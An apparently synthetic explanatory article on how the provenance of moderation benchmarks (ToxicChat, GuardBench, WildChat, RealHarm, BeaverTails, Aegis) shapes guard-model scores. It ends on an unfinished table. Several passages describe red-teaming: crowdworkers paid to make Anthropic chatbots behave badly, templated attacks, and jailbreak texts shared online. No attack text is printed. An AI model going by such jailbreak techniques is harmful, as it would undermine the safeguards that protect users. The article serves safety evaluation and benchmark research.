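# How the source of a moderation benchmark affects the measured performance of guard models

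## Guard models and how they are tested

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or harmful, sometimes with a category of harm. It runs alongside a chatbot but is separate from it. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the chatbot replies, and an output guard reads the reply. Most commercial deployments of language models now use both, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the report on one guard model.

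Developers compare guards on benchmarks, which are collections of texts already labeled safe or harmful. Some texts are real messages that people sent to a chatbot. Researchers obtained others by asking people or language models to write something harmful. A guard can do well on one kind of text and badly on another, so its published score depends partly on where the benchmark's texts came from.

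### Prompts, responses and refusals

The first tools used to moderate chatbots were built to moderate online comments. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard model of that name, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that these tools fit chatbots poorly because each enforced one fixed set of rules and none separated the risk in a user's prompt from the risk in the chatbot's response. Llama Guard treats classifying prompts and classifying responses as two tasks. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe prompt. The chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is an unsafe response in the category of criminal planning.

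Llama Guard is a language model. Its input has four parts: a list of harm categories with a description of what each one forbids, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the output format. The list of categories is the policy, the written rule for which content counts as harmful. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the guard. The first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" serves as a score, and an operator can set how high it must be before the system blocks content. HaloGuard 2.0 instead produces a probability after every fragment of the chatbot's reply, so an application can stop the reply partway through.

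Chatbots can also refuse requests themselves, as a result of their training. A guard is a separate safeguard, a filter placed around the chatbot. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists ease of updating as one advantage of such filters.

A classifier that detects only harmful responses cannot identify unnecessary refusals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. One chatbot explains the command, and another declines to help with violence. Both replies are harmless, so the classifier gives them the same label. The paper's guard model, also called WildGuard, therefore classifies prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately.

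Harmful prompts very often get harmless answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven chatbot models and collected 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. Slightly over half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the two labels agreed on just 50.46% of the pairs. Part of the disagreement arises because two of the four collections that supplied the prompts define "malicious" as an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions, rather than a request for harmful help. Even allowing for this, a guard's scores on prompts and on responses measure different abilities, so it makes little sense to compare them.

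### Recall, false positives, precision and F1

Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 prompts, 100 of them labelled harmful, and a guard flags 170. The counts below are invented.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Labelled safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items labelled harmful, here 10%. Four measures of the guard follow from the same table:

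- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. Some authors report specificity instead, the share of safe items let through, which here is 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are labelled harmful: 80 of 170, or 47%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it comes to 0.59, which most papers would print as 59.3.

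Accuracy would be misleading here, because this guard labels 89% of the prompts correctly and a guard that never flagged anything would label 90% correctly. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the 810 safe prompts that the guard correctly left unflagged. As a harmonic mean, F1 also stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A guard that flagged all 1,000 prompts would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, giving it an F1 of 18.

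A drawback of F1 is that it combines misses and false alarms, which operators may weigh very differently. A company with a clinical tool may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while one with a creative-writing tool may prefer the reverse. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, therefore gives recall and specificity alongside the average F1.

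F1 also describes a guard at a single threshold. Some studies instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) decided against this metric in *GuardBench* because they found that it gave too much weight to precision in a yes-or-no task and because, unlike F1 and recall, it needs probabilities.

### Where the texts and the labels come from

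A benchmark's provenance is who or what wrote its texts, how its builders selected them, and who labelled them. Benchmarks fall into roughly three kinds by where their texts came from.

A log-based benchmark is a sample of prompts that real users typed to a chatbot. The standard example is ToxicChat, which takes its prompts from the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot. About 7% of the 5,083 prompts in its test set are toxic.

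An elicited benchmark contains harmful or borderline texts that people wrote on request or that researchers wrote themselves. XSTest, for example, has 450 handwritten prompts, 250 of which are safe questions worded to sound dangerous.

A generated benchmark is one in which a language model wrote most of the prompts. WildGuardTest, the test set Rao and colleagues built along with their guard model, began as 1,725 synthetic prompt-response pairs.

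Some of the three kinds are much more common than others. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open data sets on the safety of language models. About half were written by hand, in most cases by the accompanying paper's own authors. Of the 102 data sets released from 2023 on, 21 consisted entirely of model-written prompts or questions. Very few contained natural conversations between users and chatbots. Reuse is also growing. Of the 59 data sets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones, so two benchmarks with different names may share texts.

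Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, drew on that review to assemble GuardBench, a collection of 40 data sets for testing guards. They kept 35 of the more than 100 candidates they examined. A data set qualified if it was public, in English and under a permissive licence, if its texts could serve as prompts or chat, and if its labels fell within commonly recognised categories of harm. They excluded posts from social networks, reasoning that people write differently there and that the harm in such collections is mostly hate. They also excluded jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in elaborate text meant to trick a chatbot into complying, but kept the bare requests inside them. Finally, they excluded data sets with machine-made labels, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, which further reduced the amount of log-based material.

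Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe because the harm categories differed too much across data sets to fit a common scheme. For some data sets, they had to choose a cutoff themselves. ProsocialDialog, for example, grades conversations on five levels from "casual" to "needs intervention", and they labeled the lower three safe and the upper two unsafe.

GuardBench's catalogue has one column for who wrote the texts and another for how the labels came about. A label is either the judgement of annotators or a product of construction. In the second case nobody judged the items one by one: a text counts as harmful because its maker set out to produce a harmful text. Counting the 35 existing data sets by both columns gives this:

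| Who wrote the texts | Labels from annotators | Labels by construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| A language model | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| People and a model | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Templates filled with varying words | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 12 | 35 |

In this catalogue, the source of a text and the source of its label are nearly always linked. Ten of the eleven model-written sets are labelled by construction, so no one checked whether each text turned out as harmful as intended. If a guard does worse on those sets than on the human-written ones, the cause may be the model's prose or incorrect labels, and the catalogue alone is not enough to tell which. WildGuardTest, which is not in GuardBench, helps separate the two because a model wrote the texts and three human annotators judged each pair.

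Nineteen of the 40 data sets contain only unsafe items. A guard cannot produce false positives on these sets, so its precision is 100% if it flags anything at all. Bassani and Sanchez therefore report only recall on them. A guard that flagged every message would get a perfect score, and they warn against taking a good result on these sets as evidence of general quality.

The remaining five data sets are new. Four are machine translations of the English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, with 30,852 prompts each. The fifth, UnsafeQA, has 22,180 answers to unsafe requests. A model without the usual safety training wrote these answers, with instructions to answer some requests safely and others unsafely.

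The catalogue's codes do not quite match the three kinds of provenance. "Human" covers both ToxicChat, whose prompts came from people using a chatbot, and XSTest, whose prompts came from people designing a test. It also covers the OpenAI moderation set, a widely used collection of 1,680 texts, but this code looks wrong or at least incomplete. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which released the set, states in a footnote that its texts came from CommonCrawl, an archive of public web pages, and from a language model. OpenAI used its own user traffic for training and internal tests but kept that data private.

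Mixtures like this are normal. For Llama Guard's training and test data, Inan and colleagues took prompts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an Anthropic chatbot, had a Llama model write new responses, and gave both to Meta's in-house experts to label. The jailbreak prompts in WildGuardTest are synthetic but use tactics from real conversations. The terms "log-based", "elicited" and "generated" describe a benchmark's main source, but its other sources can still matter.

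### Four differences behind a score

The choice of benchmark can change which of two guard models scores higher. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists F1 scores on prompts for several guards, including ShieldGemma-9B, from Google, and WildGuard-7B, from Rao and colleagues.

| Guard | OpenAI moderation set | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.1 | 54.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 72.1 | 88.9 |

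ShieldGemma leads WildGuard by 10 points in the first column but trails it by almost 35 in the second. Two benchmarks can differ in three ways that affect such scores, and a fourth factor depends on both the benchmark and the guard.

One benchmark's harmful items may be harder to recognise than another's, which lowers recall. The same may be true of its safe items, which raises the false-positive rate. The OpenAI set consists of web and model-written passages labelled for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. WildGuardTest consists of requests to a chatbot, many of them phrased as jailbreaks, and its 13 categories also include privacy and misinformation. Artificial Analysis notes that ShieldGemma is advertised as covering only four categories, so WildGuardTest may include harmful items that ShieldGemma was not built to catch.

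A guard's F1 can change with prevalence, the share of benchmark items that are harmful, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. When a larger share of items is safe, false positives make up more of what the guard flags, which lowers its precision. In the six English response benchmarks on which Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0, prevalence ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%.

A change of policy can change a text's label from safe to harmful. Markov and colleagues count "I will kill you" as violence but concede that it might be unobjectionable in a work of fiction. Policies, annotators and guards also vary in strictness, meaning how readily a borderline item is counted as harmful. The Qwen Team sees conflicts between the policies of guards and those of data sets as a reason to doubt evaluations altogether.

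**Overlap with training data.** A guard may have been trained on the test items or on close relatives of them, a problem known as contamination. Unlike the other three, contamination can raise one guard's score without changing its rival's. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on WildGuardTrain, a set of 86,759 items whose synthetic prompts come from the same process as those in WildGuardTest. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma was trained on a mix of synthetic texts and samples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The test items in the second column therefore resemble WildGuard's training data more closely than ShieldGemma's, but the four F1 scores cannot show how much of the 35 points this explains.

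## Benchmarks taken from real chatbot use

Scores on a log-based benchmark depend on which user messages its builders keep and which of those they label harmful. ToxicChat is a good example because it describes its procedure in some detail.

### The making of ToxicChat

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat* from user messages to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that chatbot users had shared online. The demo carried a notice that the service collected dialogues and might distribute them. The researchers took a random sample of the demo's conversations from 30 March to 12 April 2023 and kept only the user's first message from each. They dropped prompts of fewer than three words, most non-English prompts and other text they considered uninformative, and masked personal information.

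Four of the researchers labelled the prompts toxic or non-toxic, following definitions from a 2019 competition on offensive language in social media. In a trial, all four labelled the same 720 prompts, and a prompt counted as toxic if at least three of them marked it toxic. They found 7.22% of the prompts toxic and reported 96.11% agreement. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each called a random 7.22% of prompts toxic would agree on 87% of all prompts.

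During the trial, the team noticed jailbreak prompts whose text looked fairly harmless, and gave them an extra label.

Labelling 10,000 prompts by hand would have taken a long time, so the team looked for a tool that could set aside the plainly harmless ones. They tried OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective, an older classifier trained on user comments from sites such as Wikipedia. Neither had a threshold that separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well, but a very low score was a fairly reliable sign that a prompt was harmless. With a tolerance of 1% error in each band of scores, Perspective could clear 60.71% of the trial prompts and OpenAI's tool 40.27%. The team chose Perspective. Any prompt that scored below 10^−1.43, or about 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, became "non-toxic" without a person labelling it. On the trial data, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts. (A toxicity rate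 of 7.22% would mean 52 toxic prompts. The paper does not explain the difference.)

The team then built the full set in two stages. The table's released figures come partly from their blog post, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which gives the number of human-labelled prompts.

| | All prompts | Labelled by people | Labelled by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 7,599 | 2,931 | 4,668 |
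| Second stage | 2,756 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Released, after removals | 10,166 | 5,634 | 4,532 |

In the paper's count, 7.10% of the released prompts are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks. The blog post has 7.18% and 1.78%.

After the trial, two people reviewed each prompt the filter had not cleared, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The team also used GPT-4 to search for toxic prompts the annotators had missed. The three-out-of-four vote therefore seems to have been used only in the trial, although Inan and colleagues present it as the source of ToxicChat's labels in general and credit it with reducing noise.

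### What the filter misses

One miss in 48 is weak evidence for a filter that labelled almost half of the data set. About 437 of the trial prompts fell below the threshold, and one of those was toxic. At the same rate, the 4,668 prompts cleared in the first stage would include about 11 toxic ones, but with only one observed miss, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost none to about 60. The estimate of 11 is probably too low, because the team chose the threshold on the same 720 prompts it used to count the misses.

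The toxic prompts that the filter misses are probably implicit ones, such as a politely worded question that invites a racist answer, rather than a random selection. Chatbot users may ask such questions, but Perspective was trained on comments, where people tend to state their views directly. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts and 1.2% of its jailbreaks. The filter's threshold is far lower, so it misses much less.

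The second stage could provide a better estimate. The paper's description suggests that the team labelled those 2,756 prompts without filtering them first. If so, anyone could run them through Perspective and count the toxic prompts that score below the threshold. Lin and colleagues do not report this count.

### Two versions of the ToxicChat test set

Lin and colleagues randomly split the 10,166 prompts into training and test halves of 5,083 each. They wrote that they evaluated classifiers only on the human-labelled part because prompts very likely to be harmless would have little or no effect on the assessment.

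Later papers have used both versions. Bassani and Sanchez included all 5,083 prompts in GuardBench, and *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* still reported an F1 on all of them in September 2026. The *WildGuard* paper used the 2,853 human-labelled prompts. So did *Granite Guardian* (2024), the report on IBM's guard model, and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which presents a guard for Taiwanese Mandarin. *ExpGuard* calls the 2,853 prompts simply the ToxicChat test set.

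The larger version includes the filter's labels. *Granite Guardian* reports 2,491 safe and 362 harmful prompts in the human-labelled part, which leaves 2,230 others in the test half. A random split of the 4,532 filter-labelled prompts would put about that many there. The harmful prompts fit this explanation too. The 362 make up 7.1% of the 5,083 prompts in the test half, which matches the toxicity rate of the whole data set, so hardly any of the remaining 2,230 can be labelled harmful.

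About 44% of the labels in the larger version therefore came from Perspective. GuardBench's catalogue nevertheless lists ToxicChat's labels as manual, although Bassani and Sanchez excluded other data sets because tools such as Perspective had labelled them.

If the 2,230 filter-labelled prompts all count as safe, adding them can lower a guard's F1 but cannot raise it. Recall stays the same because no harmful items are added, while any flag on the added prompts counts as a false positive. Suppose a guard catches 290 of the 362 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 125 of the 2,491 safe ones. Its F1 is 74.6, but falls to 70.6 if it also flags 45 of the added prompts. Four points can be enough to change a guard's place in a ranking, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

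Both versions bias the results. On the larger one, a guard that flags a toxic prompt Perspective missed is given a false positive, while Perspective, at its usual threshold, cannot get any of the filter-labelled prompts wrong. The smaller version avoids both problems, but 12.7% of its prompts are harmful, well above the proportion in the demo's traffic. Its safe prompts also include a disproportionate number to which Perspective gave at least slightly raised toxicity scores, so a guard will probably raise more false alarms on them than in ordinary use. The smaller version still seems better for comparing guards, because people labelled everything in it.

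The original paper's results may not all come from the smaller version. The paper reports a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3% for HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The test half has about 360 toxic prompts, so HateBERT would have flagged roughly 4,400 prompts, far more than the human-labelled part contains. Either the authors scored this model on all 5,083 prompts or one of the figures is wrong.

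ToxicChat is also a poor test for output guards. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation framework, examined disagreements with ToxicChat's labels and found conversations where the chatbot's reply was empty. A system that judges replies will rate an empty one safe, but the label may reflect a toxic prompt or a jailbreak attempt. The same conflict arises when the chatbot refuses.

### Why the OpenAI moderation set is not log data

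Guard developers often report ToxicChat alongside the OpenAI moderation set, but only ToxicChat contains user traffic. The 1,680 texts OpenAI released came from web pages and a language model, according to the footnote in Markov and colleagues mentioned earlier. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because the paper has "the Real World" in its title and discusses production data at length. The conference version omits these two sources from the footnote and says only that the texts came from publicly available data. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also describes the test set as containing only samples from public data, and reports the moderation model's scores on it.

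The released texts are labelled according to OpenAI's own policy. Besides labels for the five main categories, each text has separate yes-or-no labels for the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. In GuardBench, where a text counts as unsafe if it falls into any category, 31% of the set is unsafe.

Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of OpenAI's real traffic, scored the texts with their latest classifier and sent a selection to annotators. They chose some texts at random, some for their high scores and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators found undesired content in 3.4% of the random texts and about 40% of those chosen by score. The released set has about nine times the share of harmful text found in random traffic. Markov and colleagues could not share their production test set, for privacy and legal reasons.

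Production examples were also usually much longer than those in public data sets, and they contained few-shot prompts, in which a user shows the model several worked examples before the actual request. Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on about 90,000 public texts and found that it performed very badly at detecting self-harm in production traffic, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.06. Adding 69,000 synthetic texts raised this to only 0.09, and adding a further 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.62. This experiment was about training data, and its last step increased the amount of data as well as its realism. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a guard's score on the public set predicts its performance on OpenAI's traffic.

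### How much harmful content larger logs contain

ToxicChat is much smaller than later chat logs. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public, collected from share links found through the Internet Archive.

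Nobody has hand-labelled these collections in full. Researchers usually estimate how much harmful content they contain from the share of user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flags.

| Source of messages | Who or what judged them | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI production traffic | Annotators | 3.4% |
| ToxicChat | Researchers and the Perspective filter | 7.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI's tool | 3.08% |
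| WildChat | OpenAI's tool | 6.05% |
| ShareChat | OpenAI's tool | 2.9% |

The LMSYS figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran the tool on 1,000 randomly chosen examples. At about two turns per conversation, sampling error gives a range of roughly 2.3% to 3.8%, which could explain the gap between LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat. WildChat's rate is too high for sampling error to explain. Its service required no account, which may have attracted people who didn't want certain requests linked to their own accounts. Of the WildChat user turns that the tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual. ShareChat has the opposite selection effect, since people are presumably less likely to publish a link to a conversation that would embarrass them.

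Part of the variation also comes from the tool that does the flagging. When Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat in 2023, it had a recall of 11.7% and a precision of 84.3%. At those rates, it would flag about 1% of the prompts in a set where human annotators had found 7% toxic. OpenAI has updated the tool since then, and its policy never matched ToxicChat's definition of toxicity, so multiplying the other flagged rates by seven would not reliably correct them. But a flagged rate can be well below the rate that human annotators would find, so the 3.08% in the table is not evidence that LMSYS-Chat-1M has less harmful content than ToxicChat.

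### Why a moderation tool cannot supply the labels

Turning one of these logs into a benchmark would take little work, because it already has a million conversations and an automatic flag on every turn. But if those flags served as the correct answers, the tool that produced them would get a perfect score whatever mistakes it made. Any other guard would lose points for catching something the tool had missed, and would be rewarded for missing the same things.

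WildChat shows how much the choice of labeller could affect measured performance. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers on the user turns. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of them, Detoxify flagged 8.12%, and both flagged 3.73%. If Detoxify's flags were the labels, OpenAI's tool would have a recall of 46%, a precision of 62% and an F1 of 53, while Detoxify would have an F1 of 100. If OpenAI's flags were the labels, the F1 scores would be reversed, so the choice of labeller alone would decide which classifier ranked higher.

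Zhao and colleagues manually checked examples that only one of the tools had flagged and found that most were toxic. Many of each tool's apparent false positives, measured against the other, would therefore be correct detections. Combining the two sets of flags would correct some of these labeling errors, and 10.46% of user turns have at least one flag. Harmful turns that both tools miss would still be mislabeled, and a new guard has the most to offer on those turns.

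Bassani and Sanchez were therefore right to leave LMSYS-Chat-1M out of GuardBench. Automatic flags are more useful for choosing which messages people should label, as OpenAI did. But a sample drawn only from flagged messages would still leave out any harmful messages the tool missed.

### The case for logs and the case against

Logs are useful mainly because they contain things a test designer would not have thought of. ToxicChat has a jailbreak label because the annotators found jailbreaks during the trial. In WildChat, many jailbreak prompts were exact copies of texts circulating on social media, so the log shows which attacks people were sharing. Logs also contain harmless requests. In a sample of WildChat conversations, about 62% were requests for help with writing, many of them creative. A guard has to allow most of these requests, and a benchmark made only of harmful prompts cannot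 measure whether it does.

A random sample of logs also preserves the proportion of harmful messages, which affects precision and F1. But that proportion applies only to the service the logs came from. Yan and colleagues used the same OpenAI tool on five platforms, and the share of user turns it flagged ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. ToxicChat covers two weeks of one demo in spring 2023, and more than 99% of it is in English. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that data from busier services such as ChatGPT would better reflect the range of users and languages, but they had no access to it.

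Access to chat logs depends on consent and privacy, so no public log is a random sample of private, unobserved use. The Vicuna demo relied on a notice, while WildChat's users had to accept an agreement and then confirm it before they could chat. Yan and colleagues object that people who know they are being recorded may behave differently, and that a plain research interface lacks features that influence how people use a commercial product. Share links avoid both problems, because users decide to share only after the conversation, but they introduce a different bias because users choose which conversations others see.

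Severe harms are also difficult to test because they are so rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, a random sample the size of ToxicChat's test half would contain about two self-harm prompts and one hateful threat, too few to estimate a guard's recall. Examples of more common harms may be repetitive. A single jailbreak text appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from just 211 users.

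### RealHarm and reported failures

Researchers can also find real examples of rare harms by starting from known incidents. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, as well as social media and news reports. They kept 68 conversations in which a text chatbot had harmed the organisation running it and a substantial part of the exchange was public. They then made a safe version of each conversation by having GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies and editing the result by hand.

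Unlike ToxicChat, RealHarm tests whether a guard can detect harmful behaviour by the chatbot, which often follows an ordinary question. More than a third of the incidents involve misinformation, and others involve a chatbot that loses track of the conversation or embarrasses the company that deployed it.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems and, for comparison, prompted three general-purpose language models to act as moderators. The table shows how many conversations each one flagged.

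| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
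| *GPT-4o as moderator* | 61 | 5 |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator* | 60 | 3 |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderator* | 51 | 2 |

The paper's false-positive rates are wrong for every system that flagged any safe conversations, and most are too high. The authors divided the number of safe conversations flagged by the total number of conversations flagged, which gives one minus precision. ShieldGemma flagged 12 of the 68 safe conversations, so its false-positive rate is 18%, where the paper has 33%. The printed rates are too low only for LLM Guard and Lakera. LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68, or 51%, where the paper has 40%. Lakera flagged safe conversations almost as often as unsafe ones.

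Six of the ten moderation systems caught fewer than half of the failures, partly because most were not designed to catch some of them. A guard that checks for violence or hate, for example, cannot detect that a chatbot invented a discount. The general-purpose models had an advantage because their instructions included RealHarm's own list of hazards. Le Jeune and colleagues also scored safe and unsafe conversations differently for systems that could not read a whole conversation. In unsafe conversations, a flag on either the user's or the chatbot's messages counted as a detection, while in safe ones only a flag on the chatbot's messages counted as a false alarm. This tends to make those systems look better at distinguishing safe from unsafe conversations than they are.

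The incidents in RealHarm are a selected group, because journalists and social media users report what is striking or embarrassing, and companies keep other failures private. Almost 90% of the incidents mainly damaged a reputation, which Le Jeune and colleagues think is likely a result of relying on public reports. The set is evenly split between safe and unsafe conversations by design, so it cannot show how often chatbots fail. Le Jeune and colleagues also advise against using it as a quantitative benchmark because it is so small. With 68 failures, Granite Guardian's detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and its lead over Llama Guard is only five conversations.

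## Benchmarks written by people to elicit harm

Chat logs contain few examples of the most serious harms. Researchers can get more by paying a crowd to provoke a chatbot or by writing harmful prompts themselves. The resulting examples depend on who writes them, what instructions the writers follow and what they earn.

To make a benchmark from prompts that people wrote to elicit harm, someone has to select the prompts, usually have a chatbot answer them, and then label the prompts, the answers or both. Several widely used data sets were built this way from material that Anthropic began collecting in 2021.

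### Anthropic's red-team conversations

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack Anthropic's chatbots. Most came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 came through the freelancing site Upwork. By June 2022 the workers had produced 38,961 attacks.

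The researchers asked the workers to hold an open-ended conversation and "make the AI behave badly". They showed the workers some example topics and told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per attack. Before starting, the workers wrote a short description of their plan. The researchers did not define harm, and they encouraged workers to choose only topics they could tolerate.

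After each message, the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded.

The attacker's rating cannot serve as a label for testing a guard because it describes what the chatbot did. A plainly harmful request counts as a failed attack if the chatbot refused it. The rating is also unreliable. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the attacker had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the five grades to success or failure raised kappa only to 0.49.

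Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. This affected the wording of the attacks. Some workers used templates, for example asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing the first letter each time. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, so the habits of a small group appear throughout the collection.

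Reviewers tagged the sample of 1,000 conversations by topic. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying were the most common topics. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the less common. Workers who choose their own topics and are allowed to avoid upsetting ones will tend to cover the most severe harms less thoroughly.

### BeaverTails

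Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned these attacks into *BeaverTails*, a large set of labelled questions and answers. They kept the opening question of each conversation and added others from Safety-Prompts, a collection for assessing Chinese language models. They supplied some context for questions that seemed too short or incomplete. The prompts average just under 14 words.

Ji and colleagues describe the Anthropic questions as meticulously crafted to be provocative and deceptive. This overstates the care taken, given the template attacks. Keeping only the opening question also discards anything a worker built up to in later turns.

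The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that the team found to have weak safety alignment. They sampled several answers to each question, using a setting that makes the output more varied. More than 70 crowdworkers then judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. A pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so a harmful question can belong to a safe pair if the answer removes the risk. BeaverTails has no separate labels for prompts, so it is a test for output guards.

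The smaller BeaverTails release has 30,207 pairs from 7,774 prompts, and 57.32% of the pairs are unsafe. The larger one, BeaverTails-330k, has 333,963 entries, but these are annotations, and many concern the same pair. It has 99,734 distinct pairs from 16,851 prompts, and 55.36% of them are unsafe. Annotators agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time. Each prompt in the larger release appears with about six different answers, so a guard that misreads one prompt may misclassify several pairs, and the set provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

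The high share of unsafe pairs in BeaverTails is due in large part to Alpaca, the weak model that wrote all the answers. Mishra and colleagues tested seven chatbots with prompts that were malicious about half the time, and under 4% of the answers were harmful. The answers in BeaverTails are also short, at 61 words on average. A good score on them is only indirect evidence that a guard would catch a harmful answer from a more capable chatbot.

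### Aegis 1.0 and 2.0

Nvidia's two Aegis data sets draw on HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic release that contains the red-team attacks. The first, described in *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), uses prompts from the release's harmlessness data and answers written by a Mistral model. Its 26,541 examples include prompts on their own, single exchanges and longer conversations.

Twelve annotators labelled the examples, with at least three labels for each. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering. Besides "safe" and the categories of harm, they could choose "Needs Caution" when there was too little context to decide. The test set has 639 unsafe examples, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones. Unsafe examples make up 53% of the test set if the ambiguous ones count as safe and 66% if they count as unsafe.

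*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to 34,248 examples and added prompts from three sources: Do-Anything-Now, Do-Not-Answer and AART. The paper contrasts its approach with data sets built from synthetic prompts and describes its own potentially harmful prompts as coming from real-world interactions. That description fits Do-Anything-Now, a collection of jailbreaks found in circulation. It doesn't fit the HH-RLHF prompts well, because crowdworkers wrote those attacks for pay, and it fits AART even less, since the name stands for AI-assisted red-teaming.

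Mistral-7B answered many of the harmful prompts, so the set was short of refusals. The team had Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, write 5,200 of them and labelled all of these safe without human review. People labelled the other 29,048 examples: 15,012 as unsafe, 10,196 as safe and 3,840 as needing caution. (The paper reports 86,736 annotations in total, the same number as for Aegis 1.0, and at least three per example. Three for each of 29,048 examples would already be 87,144, so the total may be left over from the earlier paper.)

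The annotators gave each conversation a single label, from which the team derived separate labels for the prompt and the answer. If the conversation was safe, the team labeled both parts safe. If it was unsafe, the team automatically labeled the prompt unsafe and had three language models vote on the answer. An innocent question to which Mistral gave a harmful reply would therefore be labeled a harmful prompt, and an input guard that let it through would lose recall.

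The choice of the three voting models also matters. Ghosh and colleagues could not use WildGuard directly because of its licence. They tried several combinations of models and instructions and kept one whose labels correlated well with WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. When they tested existing guards on the Aegis 2.0 answers, WildGuard came first with an F1 of 83.5, and Llama Guard 2 came second with 67.4. Some of that lead may be due to the labels having been selected to resemble WildGuard's.

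| Data set | Size | Source of prompts | Source of answers | Who labelled it | Harm categories | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
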